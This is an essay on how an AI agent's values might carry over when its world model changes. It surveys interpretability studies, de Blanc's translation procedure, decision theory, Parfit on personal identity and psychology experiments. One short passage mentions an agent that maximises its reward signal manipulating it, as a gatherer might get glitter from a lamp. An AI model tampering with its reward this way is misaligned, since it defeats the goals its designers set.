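Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identified two ways in which larger models can seem more alike than they are. Wide representations score above zero on many similarity measures even when they are unrelated. Researchers also usually report the best match among all pairs of layers, so deeper models have more chances to match by luck. To correct for both, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pictures and captions many times and counted only the similarity above what the shuffled pairs produced. The correlation between similarity and language ability then fell from 0.86 to 0.45 on one common measure of overall similarity, but stayed near 0.85 for neighbor overlap. They concluded that networks converge on which things are near which, but not on how far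 apart those things are.

This agreement extends beyond close neighbors. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) joined all the items in each model into one tree with the shortest possible total length, then counted the links that two models shared. This score also tended to rise with capability. But agreement dropped quickly once the models had to match on distance too. In one version of the test, a 10% difference in the length of a shared link cut its weight by about 60%, and only 39% of the neighbor agreement remained. When the test was ten times stricter, less than 6% remained.

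The small size of the original collection also made the evidence for the hypothesis look stronger. When Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, increased the number of items to search from 1,024 to 15 million, the average overlap between the image and language models' ten nearest neighbors fell from 0.135 to 0.008. In a small collection, the nearest item to a car may be whatever other car is there, so the two models agree. In a large one, the image model's nearest neighbors are cars in the same pose, while the language model's are captions about the same make of car. Koepke and colleagues found that image and language models agree well on broad categories but organize the details within them differently.

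A value for something as broad as cars or dogs would therefore probably have a counterpart in a differently trained network, while a value that depends on fine distinctions might not. But comparing pictures with text is a harsher test than a single agent faces when it learns more. In the same experiments, pairs of models trained on the same kind of data continued to agree as the collection grew. An agent whose senses stay the same seems more like one of those pairs, so the lack of detailed agreement between images and text is a bigger problem for matching an AI's concepts to human ones than for an agent keeping its own.

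### Data on a human scale

A 2026 essay argues that even the remaining agreement between models is weak evidence about the structure of reality. Image models learn from photographs that people thought worth taking, and language models learn from what people wrote about the same sorts of objects, so networks with similar learning biases should form similar concepts. The essay predicts that networks trained only on protein folding or on quantum simulations could form concepts with no everyday counterpart. Combining all these kinds of data might not help, because theories that work at different scales don't always fit together smoothly. For example, where light rays focus, they form bright patterns that ray optics can't describe and that are hard to derive from wave optics.

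The essay accepts the mathematics of natural latents but questions whether the concepts we care about will generally meet the theorem's conditions. The assumption that Alice and Bob divide the world into the same two parts is especially open to doubt if, as the essay argues, such divisions depend partly on the observer's scale and purposes.

If the essay is right, an AI has good reason to keep human-like concepts while it learns from human data, and less reason once most of its data comes from its own experiments. That supports the worry about alien concepts. But an AI that acts among people still has to predict rooms, stones and companions, so its model needs some way to explain how the parts of those things are related. For redundant concepts, the theorem applies wherever the data came from. The essay's argument is strongest for an agent that no longer has much use for predictions on a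 human scale.

### How long one network keeps its concepts

Other studies follow a single network through its training, which is closer to one agent whose world model changes. Most use sparse autoencoders, which learn a dictionary of *features*. Each feature stands for a pattern in the network's internal activity, and only a few are active at any time. Researchers can check whether a feature in one snapshot of the network has a match in a later one.

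Stecher, Radovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Features have life history. And we should care*, did this with seven snapshots each of two small language models, Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. They counted a feature as persisting if it kept responding to much the same text. They divided the features present after 1,000 of the 143,000 training steps into quarters by how widely each responded. In the smaller model, 43% of the broadest quarter and 0.6% of the narrowest lasted until the end of training. The figures for the larger model were 38% and 0.4%. If the survival rates for the middle two quarters fall between those for the broadest and narrowest, between 11% and 32% of all the early features in the smaller model survived.

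About 50 features in each model were present in most of the snapshots, and the models relied on them heavily. Removing all 51 from the smaller model raised its prediction error by 0.90 nats, from a normal level of about 2.9. Removing 52 others that were active about as often, but had no more specialized features nested within them, made no measurable difference. Nearly all of the 0.90 increase came from 19 features that mostly respond to broken characters and other text-encoding artifacts. Removing the other 32, which were easier to interpret, raised the error by only about 0.001 nats. So the lasting features that most affected prediction were not ones that a value would plausibly be about.

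These shares depend on the dictionaries as well as the networks. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports how many features reappear when researchers train a second dictionary from a different random start. With 64 features active at a time, 64% reappeared, and with 256 almost none did. A feature that seems to vanish between snapshots may therefore still be in the network but missing from the later dictionary. Reappearance also generally increased with the amount of training data, up to a billion tokens, whereas Stecher and colleagues trained each of their main dictionaries on about 256,000 samples. The true survival rate could be much higher than they measured.

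Unstable dictionaries probably don't explain the whole gap between broad and narrow features, because a feature's activation frequency was a poor predictor of whether it reappeared. Ranking features by frequency placed a stable feature above an unstable one 61% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, avoided the problem of matching dictionaries by fitting a single dictionary to several snapshots. They searched three models, each with about a billion parameters, for features that affect subject-verb agreement. In Pythia-1B, early features responded to fragments such as "-ans", and later ones to groups such as plural nouns for people. The model's accuracy hardly changed between 4 billion and 286 billion training tokens, yet new features kept appearing and gaining influence. In BLOOM, a multilingual model, separate features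 for different languages merged into shared ones.

These changes resemble the situation of Alice and Bob, since the model gave much the same answers before and after but used different concepts to reach them. Stable behavior is therefore weak evidence that the concepts behind it are stable. A merger could also make a value lose its target without any new discovery about the world. If a value depended on the French version of a feature, the merged feature would no longer pick out French.

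A feature can also survive in a different part of the network. Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*, tracked image models across training time and layers. The layer where a feature was easiest to detect often shifted early in training, more often towards the input than away from it. These shifts became less common later, and the deeper layers settled first.

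All of this research is on networks trained from scratch, and the turnover was fastest at the start. This favors Turner's plan, in which the AI acquires its values after it has a good world model, because the concepts available to a value should be more durable by then. None of the studies tested what happens when a mature network learns something that overturns one of its concepts, so they provide little evidence about the ontology shifts that matter most to the three views.

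### When the value no longer reads the concept

A concept can survive in a network even when the part that used it no longer can. *Learning to Read Out* (He, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines this gap in the readout, the final set of weights that turns a language model's internal state into scores for possible next words. After 1,000 training steps, Pythia-1B continued "The keys to the cabinet" with "is". When the researchers passed the same internal state through the readout from the end of training, the result was "are". A simple classifier could also tell from the early internal states whether the subject was singular or plural, so the information was present before the readout had learned to use it.

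Like a readout, a value uses part of the network's internal state to influence behavior. In the experiment by He and colleagues, the readout lagged behind a new concept. For an established value, the risk is that the concept's representation shifts away from the one the value learned to use. Stecher and colleagues found that what a feature responds to settles early, while its direction, the pattern of activity by which it affects the rest of the network, keeps changing for most of training. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024) also found that most directions drift considerably before they settle.

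Stecher and colleagues tested how much this matters by giving the lasting features in the finished model their directions from step 1,000. The smaller model's prediction error rose by 0.96 nats, about as much as when they removed the features. The features still responded to the right text, but the rest of the network could no longer use them. The test was extreme because the directions at step 1,000 bore little relation to the final ones, and part of the difference may come from training the dictionaries separately.

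Geometry suggests that triggers are more fragile than targets here. If a value reads a concept along a fixed direction and the concept's direction turns by θ, the signal's strength scales with cos θ, falling to 80% at 37 degrees and 50% at 60 degrees. A value that steers towards whatever gives the strongest signal would still steer in roughly the right direction, only more weakly. But if its trigger needs at least 80% of the original signal, the value stops activating at 37 degrees, and a(c) drops to zero.

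Ordinary training can repair such a mismatch if it keeps adjusting the value along with the concept. In small language models, He and colleagues found that raising the learning rate of the readout alone more quickly closed the gap between what the model encoded and what it expressed, with little effect on final performance. Similarly, a value that is active in many training situations should keep tracking its concept, because credit assignment corrects it whenever it fails to. A value that is rarely active gets few corrections, while training on prediction keeps changing the concepts it depends on. The values most tightly bound to a context are therefore probably the most likely to lose their connection to their concepts, even when the network still represents those concepts.

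## Whether there is a correct way to carry a value into new concepts

Even if a concept survives and the value still responds to it, a new distinction can leave the agent unsure what to pursue. Suppose every stone the stone-gatherer has brought home was a glittering diamond, and it values each at 1. It then learns about two kinds of stone it has never gathered, unpolished diamonds that don't glitter and moissanite, a silicon carbide crystal that glitters much as a diamond does. To choose between them, it needs a *translation rule*, a procedure that assigns values to the kinds in a new ontology based on the values in the old one. One such rule assigns value by material, and another mostly by appearance.

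| Rule | Glittering diamond | Dull diamond | Moissanite | 100 dull diamonds | 50 moissanites |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material | 1 | 1 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Appearance | 1 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 30 | 45 |

The rules agree about every stone in the gatherer's past. But if someone offers it either 100 dull diamonds or 50 moissanites, the material rule favors the diamonds and the appearance rule favors the moissanites. Seeing a million more glittering diamonds would not help it decide. Any rule that values a dull diamond at d and a moissanite at m fits the past equally well, and the choice depends only on whether m is more than twice d.

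A correct translation would therefore need a basis other than the gatherer's record. Computer scientists and economists have looked for one in the structure of the two models and in the logic of preference, and philosophers in the nature of the thing valued.

### De Blanc's corridor

De Blanc proposes a translation procedure for simple models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step the agent acts, the model moves to a new state, and the agent receives a sensor reading from the new state. For each action, a table T gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A table A gives the probability of each reading in each state. The actions and the possible readings stay the same when the model changes.

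In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four locations. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It wants to stand at the right end, which has a utility of 1, while everywhere else has 0. Then it discovers that the corridor has five locations. The procedure works like this:

1. Look for a map φ that translates each new state into a probability distribution over old states, and a map ψ that translates old states into new ones. (De Blanc writes ψ as φ⁻¹, although it need not be an exact inverse.)
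2. Check how well each model can simulate the other. To predict a step right from a new location, translate the location into the old model, apply the old table for stepping right, and translate the result back. Then compare this with the new model's own prediction.
3. Compare the sensor readings that the two models expect in corresponding states.
4. Add up all the mismatches, and adjust φ and ψ in small steps until the total stops falling.
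5. Give each new state the average utility of the old states it maps to, weighted by their probabilities under φ.

With subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one, the search minimizes

Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ ψT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣψ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁ψ),

where x ranges over the actions. D(P ‖ Q) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly Q predicts outcomes that really follow P. It is zero if they match and infinite if Q rules out something that P allows.

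De Blanc's program ran this search ten times from random starting points and found several local optima, pairs of maps that no small adjustment improves. In the best of them, each end of the new corridor maps to the same end of the old one. The new second location maps to the old second, the new fourth to the old third, and the new middle location to the old second with probability 0.503 and the old third with probability 0.496. Only the right end gets a utility of 1 from this mapping, so the agent walks to the end of the corridor. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer, though someone could argue, with some strain, that the agent should stop one step short because the corridor is longer than it expected.

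The two models don't match perfectly. In the new model, a step right from the second location leads to the middle, but predicting that step through the old model gives the middle a 28% chance and the fourth location a 72% chance. This mismatch doesn't affect an agent that wants to reach the end, but it could affect one with a different goal.

Suppose the agent had wanted to stand at the old second location, which was one step from the left end and two steps from the right end. In the longer corridor, the second location is one step from the left end, while the middle is two steps from the right end. De Blanc's procedure values the second location at 1 and the middle at 0.503. But the middle should be worth 0 if the agent cared about its distance from the left end, and 1 if it cared about its distance from the right end, in which case the second location should be worth 0. The value 0.503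 reflects how well the two models simulate each other and doesn't depend on why the agent wanted to stand at the old location.

### The instrument the old model trusted

The same thing happens with stones. Suppose the gatherer's old model has two states, bright stone and pebble, and two instruments, an eye that detects glitter and a hardness test that only diamonds pass. In the old model, bright stones pass both tests and pebbles fail both, apart from independent errors. The eye is wrong 10% of the time and the hardness test 1% of the time.

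A dull diamond fails the eye test and passes the hardness test. The old model gives this result a probability of 0.1 × 0.99 = 0.099 if the stone is a bright stone, and 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 if it is a pebble. The part of the criterion that compares sensor readings therefore maps dull diamonds to bright stones, so they are worth 1. The same calculation maps moissanites to pebbles, so they are worth 0. Swapping the two error rates would make dull diamonds worth 0 and moissanites worth 1.

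So the value follows whichever instrument was more reliable according to the old model. This is reasonable if the gatherer used glitter only as a sign of something else it wanted. It is wrong if the gatherer valued the glitter itself, since poor eyesight is no reason to care less about how things look. If the old model allowed for no errors, each new kind of stone would produce a combination of readings that was impossible under that model. Every map would then have an infinite mismatch, so the procedure could not choose between them.

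De Blanc's criterion also involves choices that the problem does not require. It counts every state equally, however rarely the agent visits it, and gives movements and sensor readings the same weight. In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc*, an online discussion of the paper, one commenter asks why the criterion uses Kullback–Leibler divergence, which changes if you swap the two distributions. Another thinks it is too early to propose any specific algorithm, because choosing an ontology raises so many hard philosophical problems. The two-instrument example supports the second commenter, because the gatherer's values reverse even though the criterion stays the same. De Blanc calls the method ad hoc and accepts that it would take too much computation for large models.

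De Blanc also considers avoiding translation by defining utility over sensor readings, which don't change with the ontology. AIXI, Marcus Hutter's theoretical model of a universal agent, takes this approach by maximizing its reward input. De Blanc rejects it because the agent's designers care about the world, and a reward signal is only a proxy that the agent might manipulate. For example, a gatherer that wanted the sight of glitter could get it from a lamp.

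### An agent that keeps one ontology

Some agents would never need to translate their values. If designers define an agent's initial probabilities and its utility over the same ontology, the agent can't abandon that ontology, whatever it observes. Either the ontology is rich enough to describe surprising observations, or the agent becomes more and more confused. In both cases its utility function still applies unchanged.

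For example, the corridor agent might explain its extra step by supposing that its third location is sticky and sometimes takes two steps to cross. It would still want to reach the fourth location, the right end. But an agent that wanted to stand at the third location would now be satisfied in two places, though its designers may have meant only one. The way the agent stretches its old ontology therefore determines which places satisfy the value, as a translation rule otherwise would.

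De Blanc suggests a middle option. A programmer specifies utility over one ontology, and before the agent is turned on, a program translates it to every ontology the agent might adopt. The agent never faces an ontological crisis, but the program still needs a rule for translating. Neither arrangement suits learned values very well, because the training that improves a network's predictions also replaces the concepts its values depend on.

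### Attaching utility to propositions

Abram Demski makes a different proposal in *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020). Many people assume that a rational agent assigns a utility to each complete physical state of the world. If the world consists of quarks and the agent cares about beauty, its utility function must compute from the quarks whether anything is beautiful. Wei Dai's coin-collecting robot crashed because its utility function could not do the same for coins.

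Demski recommends a theory due to Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, in which an agent assigns utilities to propositions such as "there is a bright stone in my bag". Chairs and quarks have equal standing, because the agent infers both from experience, and it never needs to describe a whole world. The main requirement is that utilities average correctly. If X and Y can't both be true,

U(X or Y) = [P(X)·U(X) + P(Y)·U(Y)] / [P(X) + P(Y)].

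This lets the gatherer go on valuing bright stones without defining them in terms of particles. But suppose it learns that 90% of bright stones are diamonds and 10% are moissanites. The averaging rule then requires

U(bright stone) = 0.9·U(glittering diamond) + 0.1·U(moissanite).

A bright stone is now worth 0.9 under the material rule and 0.99 under the appearance rule. If the gatherer keeps the value of both a bright stone and a glittering diamond at exactly 1, a moissanite must be worth 1 too. All three sets of values are coherent. The theory determines how the values must fit together, but not which of them should stay fixed when a concept splits.

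A reviewer of Demski's essay agrees that the ontology problem is real but finds only a hint of a solution. A full solution would have to specify what language the propositions belong to and how observations change their utilities, and include a proof that the resulting agent behaves well. Demski would prefer to build on logical induction, a theory of reasoning under limited computation, in which an agent may revise its expectations in any way that doesn't make it too easy to exploit with a series of bets. That standard seems to permit both of the gatherer's rules, since neither makes the gatherer's preferences inconsistent.

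### Growing awareness

Economists have asked how someone's beliefs and preferences should change when they learn of possibilities they had never considered. Karni and Vierø (2013), in *Reverse Bayesianism*, construct the possible states of the world from the actions a person can take and the results those actions might have. Each state specifies the result of every available action, so two actions with two possible results give 2² = 4 states. If the person discovers a third result, there are 3² = 9 states, including the original four. If they discover a third action instead, there are 2³ = 8, because each original state splits in two, one for each possible result of the new action.

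In ordinary Bayesian learning, the person rules out some states and the probabilities of the others grow in proportion. In Karni and Vierø's theory, the probabilities of the old states shrink in proportion when awareness grows. Suppose the gatherer assigns a 60% probability to finding a glittering diamond at some site and 40% to finding a pebble. If it then learns about moissanite and gives it a probability of 20%, the others become 48% and 32%, still in a ratio of three to two. The theory doesn't determine the 20%. Karni and Vierø reply that ordinary Bayesian theory doesn't determine the probabilities a person starts with either.

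Their theory treats values similarly. It assumes that a person's ranking of gambles over the old results stays the same, so the new utility function agrees with the old one on every old result. If a diamond was worth 1, a copper coin 0.4 and a pebble 0, they keep those values, while moissanite may have any value. In a later paper, Karni and Vierø quote the economist Kelvin Lancaster, who in 1966 called a theory "remarkably empty" if it could make no use of a consumer's preferences among existing goods once a new good appeared. This criticism applies to their own theory only for choices that involve the new good.

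The theory preserves old values when a discovery adds a category but not when it splits one, because its assumption about gambles applies only to results that appear in both the old model and the new one. If the gatherer already had the category "glittering diamond" and only added moissanite, the assumption would cover the value of glittering diamonds. But the gatherer's old category was "bright stone", which the new model replaces with glittering diamonds and moissanites. Neither was in the old model, so the assumption doesn't determine the value of either.

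Later versions cover more kinds of discovery. Karni and Vierø (2016) let people assign a utility to consequences they cannot yet imagine, so someone who expects surprises can prepare for them. Karni, Valenzuela-Stookey and Vierø (2020) allow a discovery to rule out states the person used to consider possible, which is closer to the case of a believer who concludes that there is no God.

### When old comparisons should change

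Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that reverse Bayesianism isn't a general requirement of rationality even for beliefs. In one of their examples, you are going to a cinema that might show a thriller or a comedy, in French or German. You then realize that the language might be easy or difficult. You think the cinema's owner is simple-minded and would choose a film with easy language, which you associate with thrillers. You can now reasonably think a thriller is more likely, relative to a comedy, than you did before.

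A defender of the rule could say that your awareness first grew without affecting the old ratio, and that you then learned something that changed it. Steele and Stefánsson find this artificial, because nothing prompted the later learning. They argue that a new distinction changes the set of possibilities each old proposition covers, so we can't cleanly separate the beliefs it affects from the ones it doesn't.

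Others think this gives up too much. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, argues that we need a theory of how a person's set of possibilities changes before we can state a rule for extending beliefs to the new set. De Canson, in *The Nature of Awareness Growth*, defends ordinary Bayesianism by treating every growth in awareness as a finer division of possibilities the person already had.

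The criticism applies to values too. Suppose the gatherer prefers a bright stone to a copper coin, then learns what radioactivity is and that many bright stones are radioactive. It now has a good reason to prefer the coin, even though both options were already familiar. Keeping old rankings is a sensible default only when the new distinction doesn't affect the reasons for them.

In *Beyond Uncertainty*, Steele and Stefánsson take an agent's basic values as given but propose a constraint on its preferences. An agent that expects greater awareness alone to reverse one of its preferences should reverse it now. Otherwise it might pay to remove an option that its better-informed self would choose. Steele and Stefánsson exclude transformative experiences that change the agent's fundamental values, and the splitting of a valued concept may be one of these.

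The gatherer might try to hedge between its two rules. If it gives the material rule a probability of p, the 100 dull diamonds are worth 100p + 30(1 − p) and the 50 moissanites are worth 45(1 − p). The diamonds are better when p is above about 13%. The comparison makes sense because both rules assign 1 to a glittering diamond and 0 to a pebble, so they share a scale. But it isn't clear what p is the probability of. If there is a fact about what the gatherer valued all along, p measures its uncertainty about that fact. Otherwise, p is only the weight the gatherer has decided to give the material rule.

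### Parfit on survival

Philosophers have debated a similar problem about personal survival, which most people value. In *The Unimportance of Identity*, Derek Parfit defends what he calls reductionism, the view that a person's existence just consists in the existence of a body and a series of thoughts, experiences and other events, with no soul or other separate entity.

Parfit imagines operations that replace some percentage of your cells with exact duplicates. If surgeons replace none, the person who wakes up is you. Suppose that if they replace all of them, the result is only a replica. Then there would have to be a point at which replacing a few more cells made the difference between you and someone else. No one could ever find that point, because whoever woke up would always be inclined to believe they were you. Parfit concludes that for some percentages the question "will that be me?"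 has no answer, and that we could know everything about what happened without answering it.

De Blanc's procedure might translate such an operation as half survival and half death, just as it divided the middle of the corridor between two old locations. On Parfit's view, this half could not be the chance that you survive, because there is no hidden fact about whether you do.

*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* explains how Parfit argues from this that identity is not what matters. In his thought experiment, a surgeon divides your brain and puts each half into a body just like yours, and two people wake up with your memories and character. They can't both be you, since they are two people, and there is no reason to pick one. Yet this outcome seems about as good as ordinary survival. Parfit infers that what matters is the psychological connections, such as memories and intentions, that link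 you to a future person. In a reply to critics, Parfit (1987) calls most people's beliefs about their identity false and suggests that giving them up might affect some of their emotions and moral principles.

The person facing division is in much the same position as the stone-gatherer. Every morning until now, the person who woke up was both identical to and psychologically connected with them, so they never had to choose between identity and psychological connection in caring about their future.

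### Johnston's defense of ordinary concern

Parfit's argument relies on a translation rule of its own, that if one fact just consists in others, only those others can matter. Mark Johnston objects that if everything consists in fundamental particles, and particles don't matter in themselves, this rule implies that nothing matters. He holds that a whole can have value that its parts lack, as a painting does compared with its paint and canvas. Johnston (1992) writes in *Reasons and reductionism* that the boundaries we care about may correlate "not with the metaphysical joints, but only with our deepest practical concerns". He thinks that if those concerns withstand criticism, the boundaries are as deep as any.

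Parfit responded by restricting the rule to cases where the link between the two kinds of fact is conceptual. If you know that several trees are growing together on a hill, learning that there is a copse there tells you only what people call such a group. Particles and people aren't related in this way, because someone who knew everything about the particles in a man's body would still need biology and psychology to understand him. The restricted rule therefore does not imply that nothing matters. Parfit thinks identity is like the copse, because once you know all about someone's physical and psychological continuity, hearing that the person "is you" adds nothing.

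Johnston replies that we can't discover what persons consist in by examining the concept of a person. Parfit grants that good evidence of reincarnation would have counted against reductionism, so whether reductionism is true depends partly on how the world is. *Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* concludes that Parfit has no adequate answer to this, but *The Unimportance of Identity* suggests one. Parfit claims there that we could work out the facts about identity from the other facts, provided we grasp the concept of a person and aren't mistaken about the nature of persons. We would then discover empirically that there are no souls, and only the step from the other facts to the facts about identity would be conceptual.

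*Parfitian or Buddhist Reductionism* favors a more radical view, taken from Mark Siderits's interpretation of Buddhist philosophy, that persons and all other things made of parts are useful fictions. Diamonds would be fictions too, so an agent that accepted this view would still have to decide which fictions to keep valuing.

Neither Parfit nor Johnston gives the stone-gatherer a translation rule. "Bright stone" seems to be like "copse", since the old label adds nothing once the gatherer knows that a stone glitters and is a diamond. Parfit's restricted rule would have the gatherer value the glitter or the material, but wouldn't determine how much to value each. Johnston would let the gatherer go on valuing bright stones as such, which covers the stones it already has but doesn't determine the value of a moissanite. The two may agree about warmth, however. People discovered by experiment that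 heat is the motion of particles, so Parfit's restricted rule gives them no reason to stop caring about warmth.

The two philosophers also disagree about who has to justify a change. Johnston considers concern for one's own future justified unless something counts against it, whether or not we have a metaphysical theory of personal identity. Bělohrad (2014), in *Can We Do Without a Metaphysical Theory of Personal Identity in Practice?*, argues that we need such a theory to justify it. Johnston's position seems stronger for ordinary life, in which identity and continuity go together. It helps less with division, because ordinary concern has never involved two future selves. Studies of Buddhists' fear of death have tested the separate question of whether people's concern for survival changes with their beliefs.

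### Rescuing the utility function

In *Rescuing the utility function*, the Arbital entry that discusses the fireplace and the chili pepper, Eliezer Yudkowsky generalizes a default much like Johnston's. His principle is that new theories about what things are made of should not, by default, change what we value. He models it on "saving the phenomena", the requirement that a new scientific theory reproduce the observations the old one explained. An agent that valued warmth should find out which arrangements of particles correspond to what it used to call warm, and value those. In de Blanc's terms, it should find φ and keep the utilities that φ carries over.

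The principle is a recommendation rather than a prediction, since an agent can lose interest in warmth and remain consistent. An agent that adopts the principle in advance, however, has a reason to look for warmth in its new model before concluding that nothing was ever warm. The principle works well when the old concept has one clear counterpart in the new model, as temperature does when it is a natural latent.

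When a value has two counterparts, the principle of rescuing it doesn't determine which one the agent should choose. The material rule and the appearance rule both preserve everything the gatherer has valued. The gatherer could ask what its habits were for, but the answer may depend on the concepts it happens to have, as in Ruthenis's account of value compilation.

A rescue can also preserve too much. LessWrong's example of an ontological crisis in a person is a believer who loses faith in God. Suppose this person used de Blanc's procedure to rebuild their preferences. The procedure must map every new state to some old state, even if God appeared in all the old ones. In the old model, giving to the poor was part of pleasing God. In the new model, the same gifts have the same visible effects, so the procedure would map them to pleasing God and carry over the old utility. The former believer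 would go on giving as before. This is the right result if they had always cared about the poor, but if they gave only to please God, the procedure has preserved a value they no longer have any reason to hold.

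## What people's values do when their beliefs change

Shard theorists often cite people as proof that learned values can survive a change of world model. Most people who learn that their bodies are made of cells, or who give up the religion they grew up in, still love their friends. Turner used this to argue that effective learning algorithms may preserve values, because the ones in some people do, and Pope tries to explain it with the idea that a mind keeps many ontologies. Psychologists have tested parts of the claim that values survive, both in experiments lasting a few minutes and by comparing people who have held or abandoned a doctrine for years.

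### A lesson about sympathy

Soares's commander cares more about people nearby than about people far away. Ordinary donors are inconsistent in a milder way if they give more to one identifiable child than to millions described in statistics. In *Sympathy and callousness*, Small, Loewenstein and Slovic (2006) tested what happens when people learn about this tendency.

At a university in Pennsylvania, they paid 121 people $5 each to fill in an unrelated survey, then gave them a letter inviting them to donate some of the money to the charity Save the Children. Some letters had a picture and short description of a little girl, while others had facts about hunger in Africa. Half the participants first read that people react more strongly to specific victims than to statistics. The lesson's example was "Baby Jessica", who fell into a well in Texas and received over $700,000 from the public. The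 mean gifts were:

| | Letter about one girl | Letter with statistics |
|---|---|---|
| No lesson | $2.83 | $1.17 |
| Lesson | $1.36 | $1.26 |

The lesson made people almost perfectly consistent, but by reducing their gifts to the girl. Those gifts fell by $1.47, while gifts in response to the statistics rose by only 9 cents, an increase that could easily be chance. In the commander's terms, the donors settled on the weight they had been giving to distant victims.

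Small and colleagues worried that participants had read "more strongly" as "too strongly" and were trying to please the researchers. In a second experiment, with 99 people, they reworded half the lessons to state that people react less strongly to statistics, which made no detectable difference. A third experiment, with 159 people, left out the lesson. A letter about the girl alone drew $2.38 and one with the statistics alone drew $1.14, but a letter with both drew only $1.43.

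The lesson didn't significantly change how sympathetic or upset people said they were, although a sample of this size could have missed a moderate change. If their feelings persisted, the girl still triggered their sympathy, but it had less influence on what they gave. At face value, this result is closer to fragmentation than to extension, because the concern lapsed where it had been strong and didn't spread to where it had been weak. The study also tests reflection more than an ontology shift, because the participants already knew that the statistics were about children.

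Reflection doesn't always reduce concern. Small and colleagues describe an experiment in which people decided whether AIDS patients deserved subsidized treatment. When a second task distracted them, both liberals and conservatives were less willing to help patients they blamed for their own infection. Without the distraction, conservatives were still less willing, but liberals helped these patients as much as the others. The effect of thinking harder therefore depended on people's other values, as Soares would expect.

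Later studies cast doubt on the donation result. FORRT's *Sympathy and callousness*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists a 2024 replication by Maier, Wong and Feldman as failed. They found no sign that people give more to an identified victim. Identifying the victim accounted for about 6% of the variation in gifts in the original experiment, after allowing for the lesson, but 0.0% in the replication (with a 95% confidence interval reaching 0.3%). Majumder, Tai and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting the impact of singularity on the Identified Victim Effect*, repeated a related experiment with 2,003 Americans. According to FORRT's *The "identified victim" effect*, they found no difference between what people would give to one identified victim and to one unidentified victim.

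Maier and colleagues asked about hypothetical donations, whereas participants in the original study gave real money, so an effect on real donations remains possible. But the original study had only about 30 people in each condition. If people don't favor identified victims, they have no inconsistency for a lesson about that tendency to remove, and the experiment provides little evidence about how people resolve inconsistencies.

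### Free will and the wish to punish

Some of the wish to punish seems to depend on the concept of free choice, which science could revise. People blame an offender, but not a hailstorm, because they think the offender could have chosen otherwise. If they came to see human action as the product of mechanical causes, they might stop wanting retribution (making offenders suffer for what they did) but still want to deter crime and protect the public.

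In *Free Will and Punishment*, Shariff, Greene and colleagues (2014) first surveyed 244 Americans. People who believed more strongly in free will were more supportive of retribution (standardized coefficient 0.24), but belief in free will was unrelated to support for punishment that benefits society.

Three more studies tried to change the belief or followed people who were learning about the brain. In the first, 46 students read either a passage by the biologist Francis Crick attacking free will or a neutral passage. They then chose a prison sentence for a man who had beaten someone to death. The story said that treatment would almost certainly stop him from offending again and that prison would not deter anyone else, so any further time in prison would be retribution. Students who had read Crick's passage chose about five years on average, and the others chose about ten.

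The next study used articles on brain research that didn't mention free will. Among its 88 students, those who had read about the brain blamed the offender less and gave lighter sentences, by 0.73 points on a seven-point scale. This difference in sentences was smaller than in the previous study.

The last study followed students through a ten-week course. The sentences they recommended fell by 0.50 points in a neuroscience class and by 0.24 points in a geography class. Shariff and colleagues report that only the fall in the neuroscience class was significant, but the difference between the two classes was far from significant (p = 0.64). The study therefore doesn't show that learning neuroscience made students more lenient. Sentences did fall further among neuroscience students who felt they had learned more about the brain, but students' grades didn't predict how far their sentences fell.

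If these results held up, they would be a good example of fragmentation. A single wish to punish would contain two values, and the one that relied on free choice would weaken while the other persisted. But only the survey measured both values. The experiments were designed to isolate retribution, so they couldn't show that the other value persisted.

Genschow, Cracco and colleagues (2022), in *Manipulating belief in free will and its downstream consequences*, combined 145 experiments, 95 of them unpublished. Jonathan Schooler was an author of both this analysis and the 2014 paper. Reading arguments against free will lowered people's belief in it by an average of 0.29 standard deviations. Across nine experiments on punishment, punishment fell by an average of 0.15 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from a reduction of 0.36 to an increase of 0.07. Smaller studies tended to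 find larger effects, which often means that small studies with null results went unpublished. Correcting for this reduced the estimate to zero, although such corrections are unreliable with only nine experiments.

A rough calculation shows why the question is still open. If the link in the survey of 244 Americans is entirely causal, lowering belief in free will by one standard deviation lowers support for retribution by 0.24 standard deviations. The typical manipulation lowers belief by 0.29 standard deviations, so it would lower support by 0.29 × 0.24, or about 0.07. An experiment would need about 3,200 people in each of two groups to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. The experiment with Crick's text had 46 people and found an effect of 0.82, about twelve times as large. That estimate is probably much too high, but the combined evidence can't rule out a small effect.

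The experiments also tested only brief exposure. The change in belief shrank between the reading and the end of the session, and reading a single text is a poor test of what years of living with an idea would do. Genschow and colleagues mention a study in which reading such a text shifted professional judges' belief in free will but not their judgments.

### Monks who deny the self

Tibetan Buddhist monastics have lived with a revised ontology for far longer. Their tradition teaches that no self persists from one moment to the next, and that people fear death because they mistakenly believe one does. Parfit likewise expected giving up this belief to change people's emotions, but Johnston thought ordinary concern for one's future needed no metaphysical support. In *Death and the Self* (2018), Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues compared monastics in India with lay Tibetans, Bhutanese Buddhists,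 Hindus and Americans.

The monastics very strongly professed the doctrine that there is no lasting self. They rated how much they would resemble their present selves in one week, one year and five years on a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged 6, compared with 79 for Americans. All of them answered 0 when rating themselves five years ahead. In a group of 60 monastics, 95% said that the absence of a lasting self helped them cope with the thought of death, while none of the American Christians said so.

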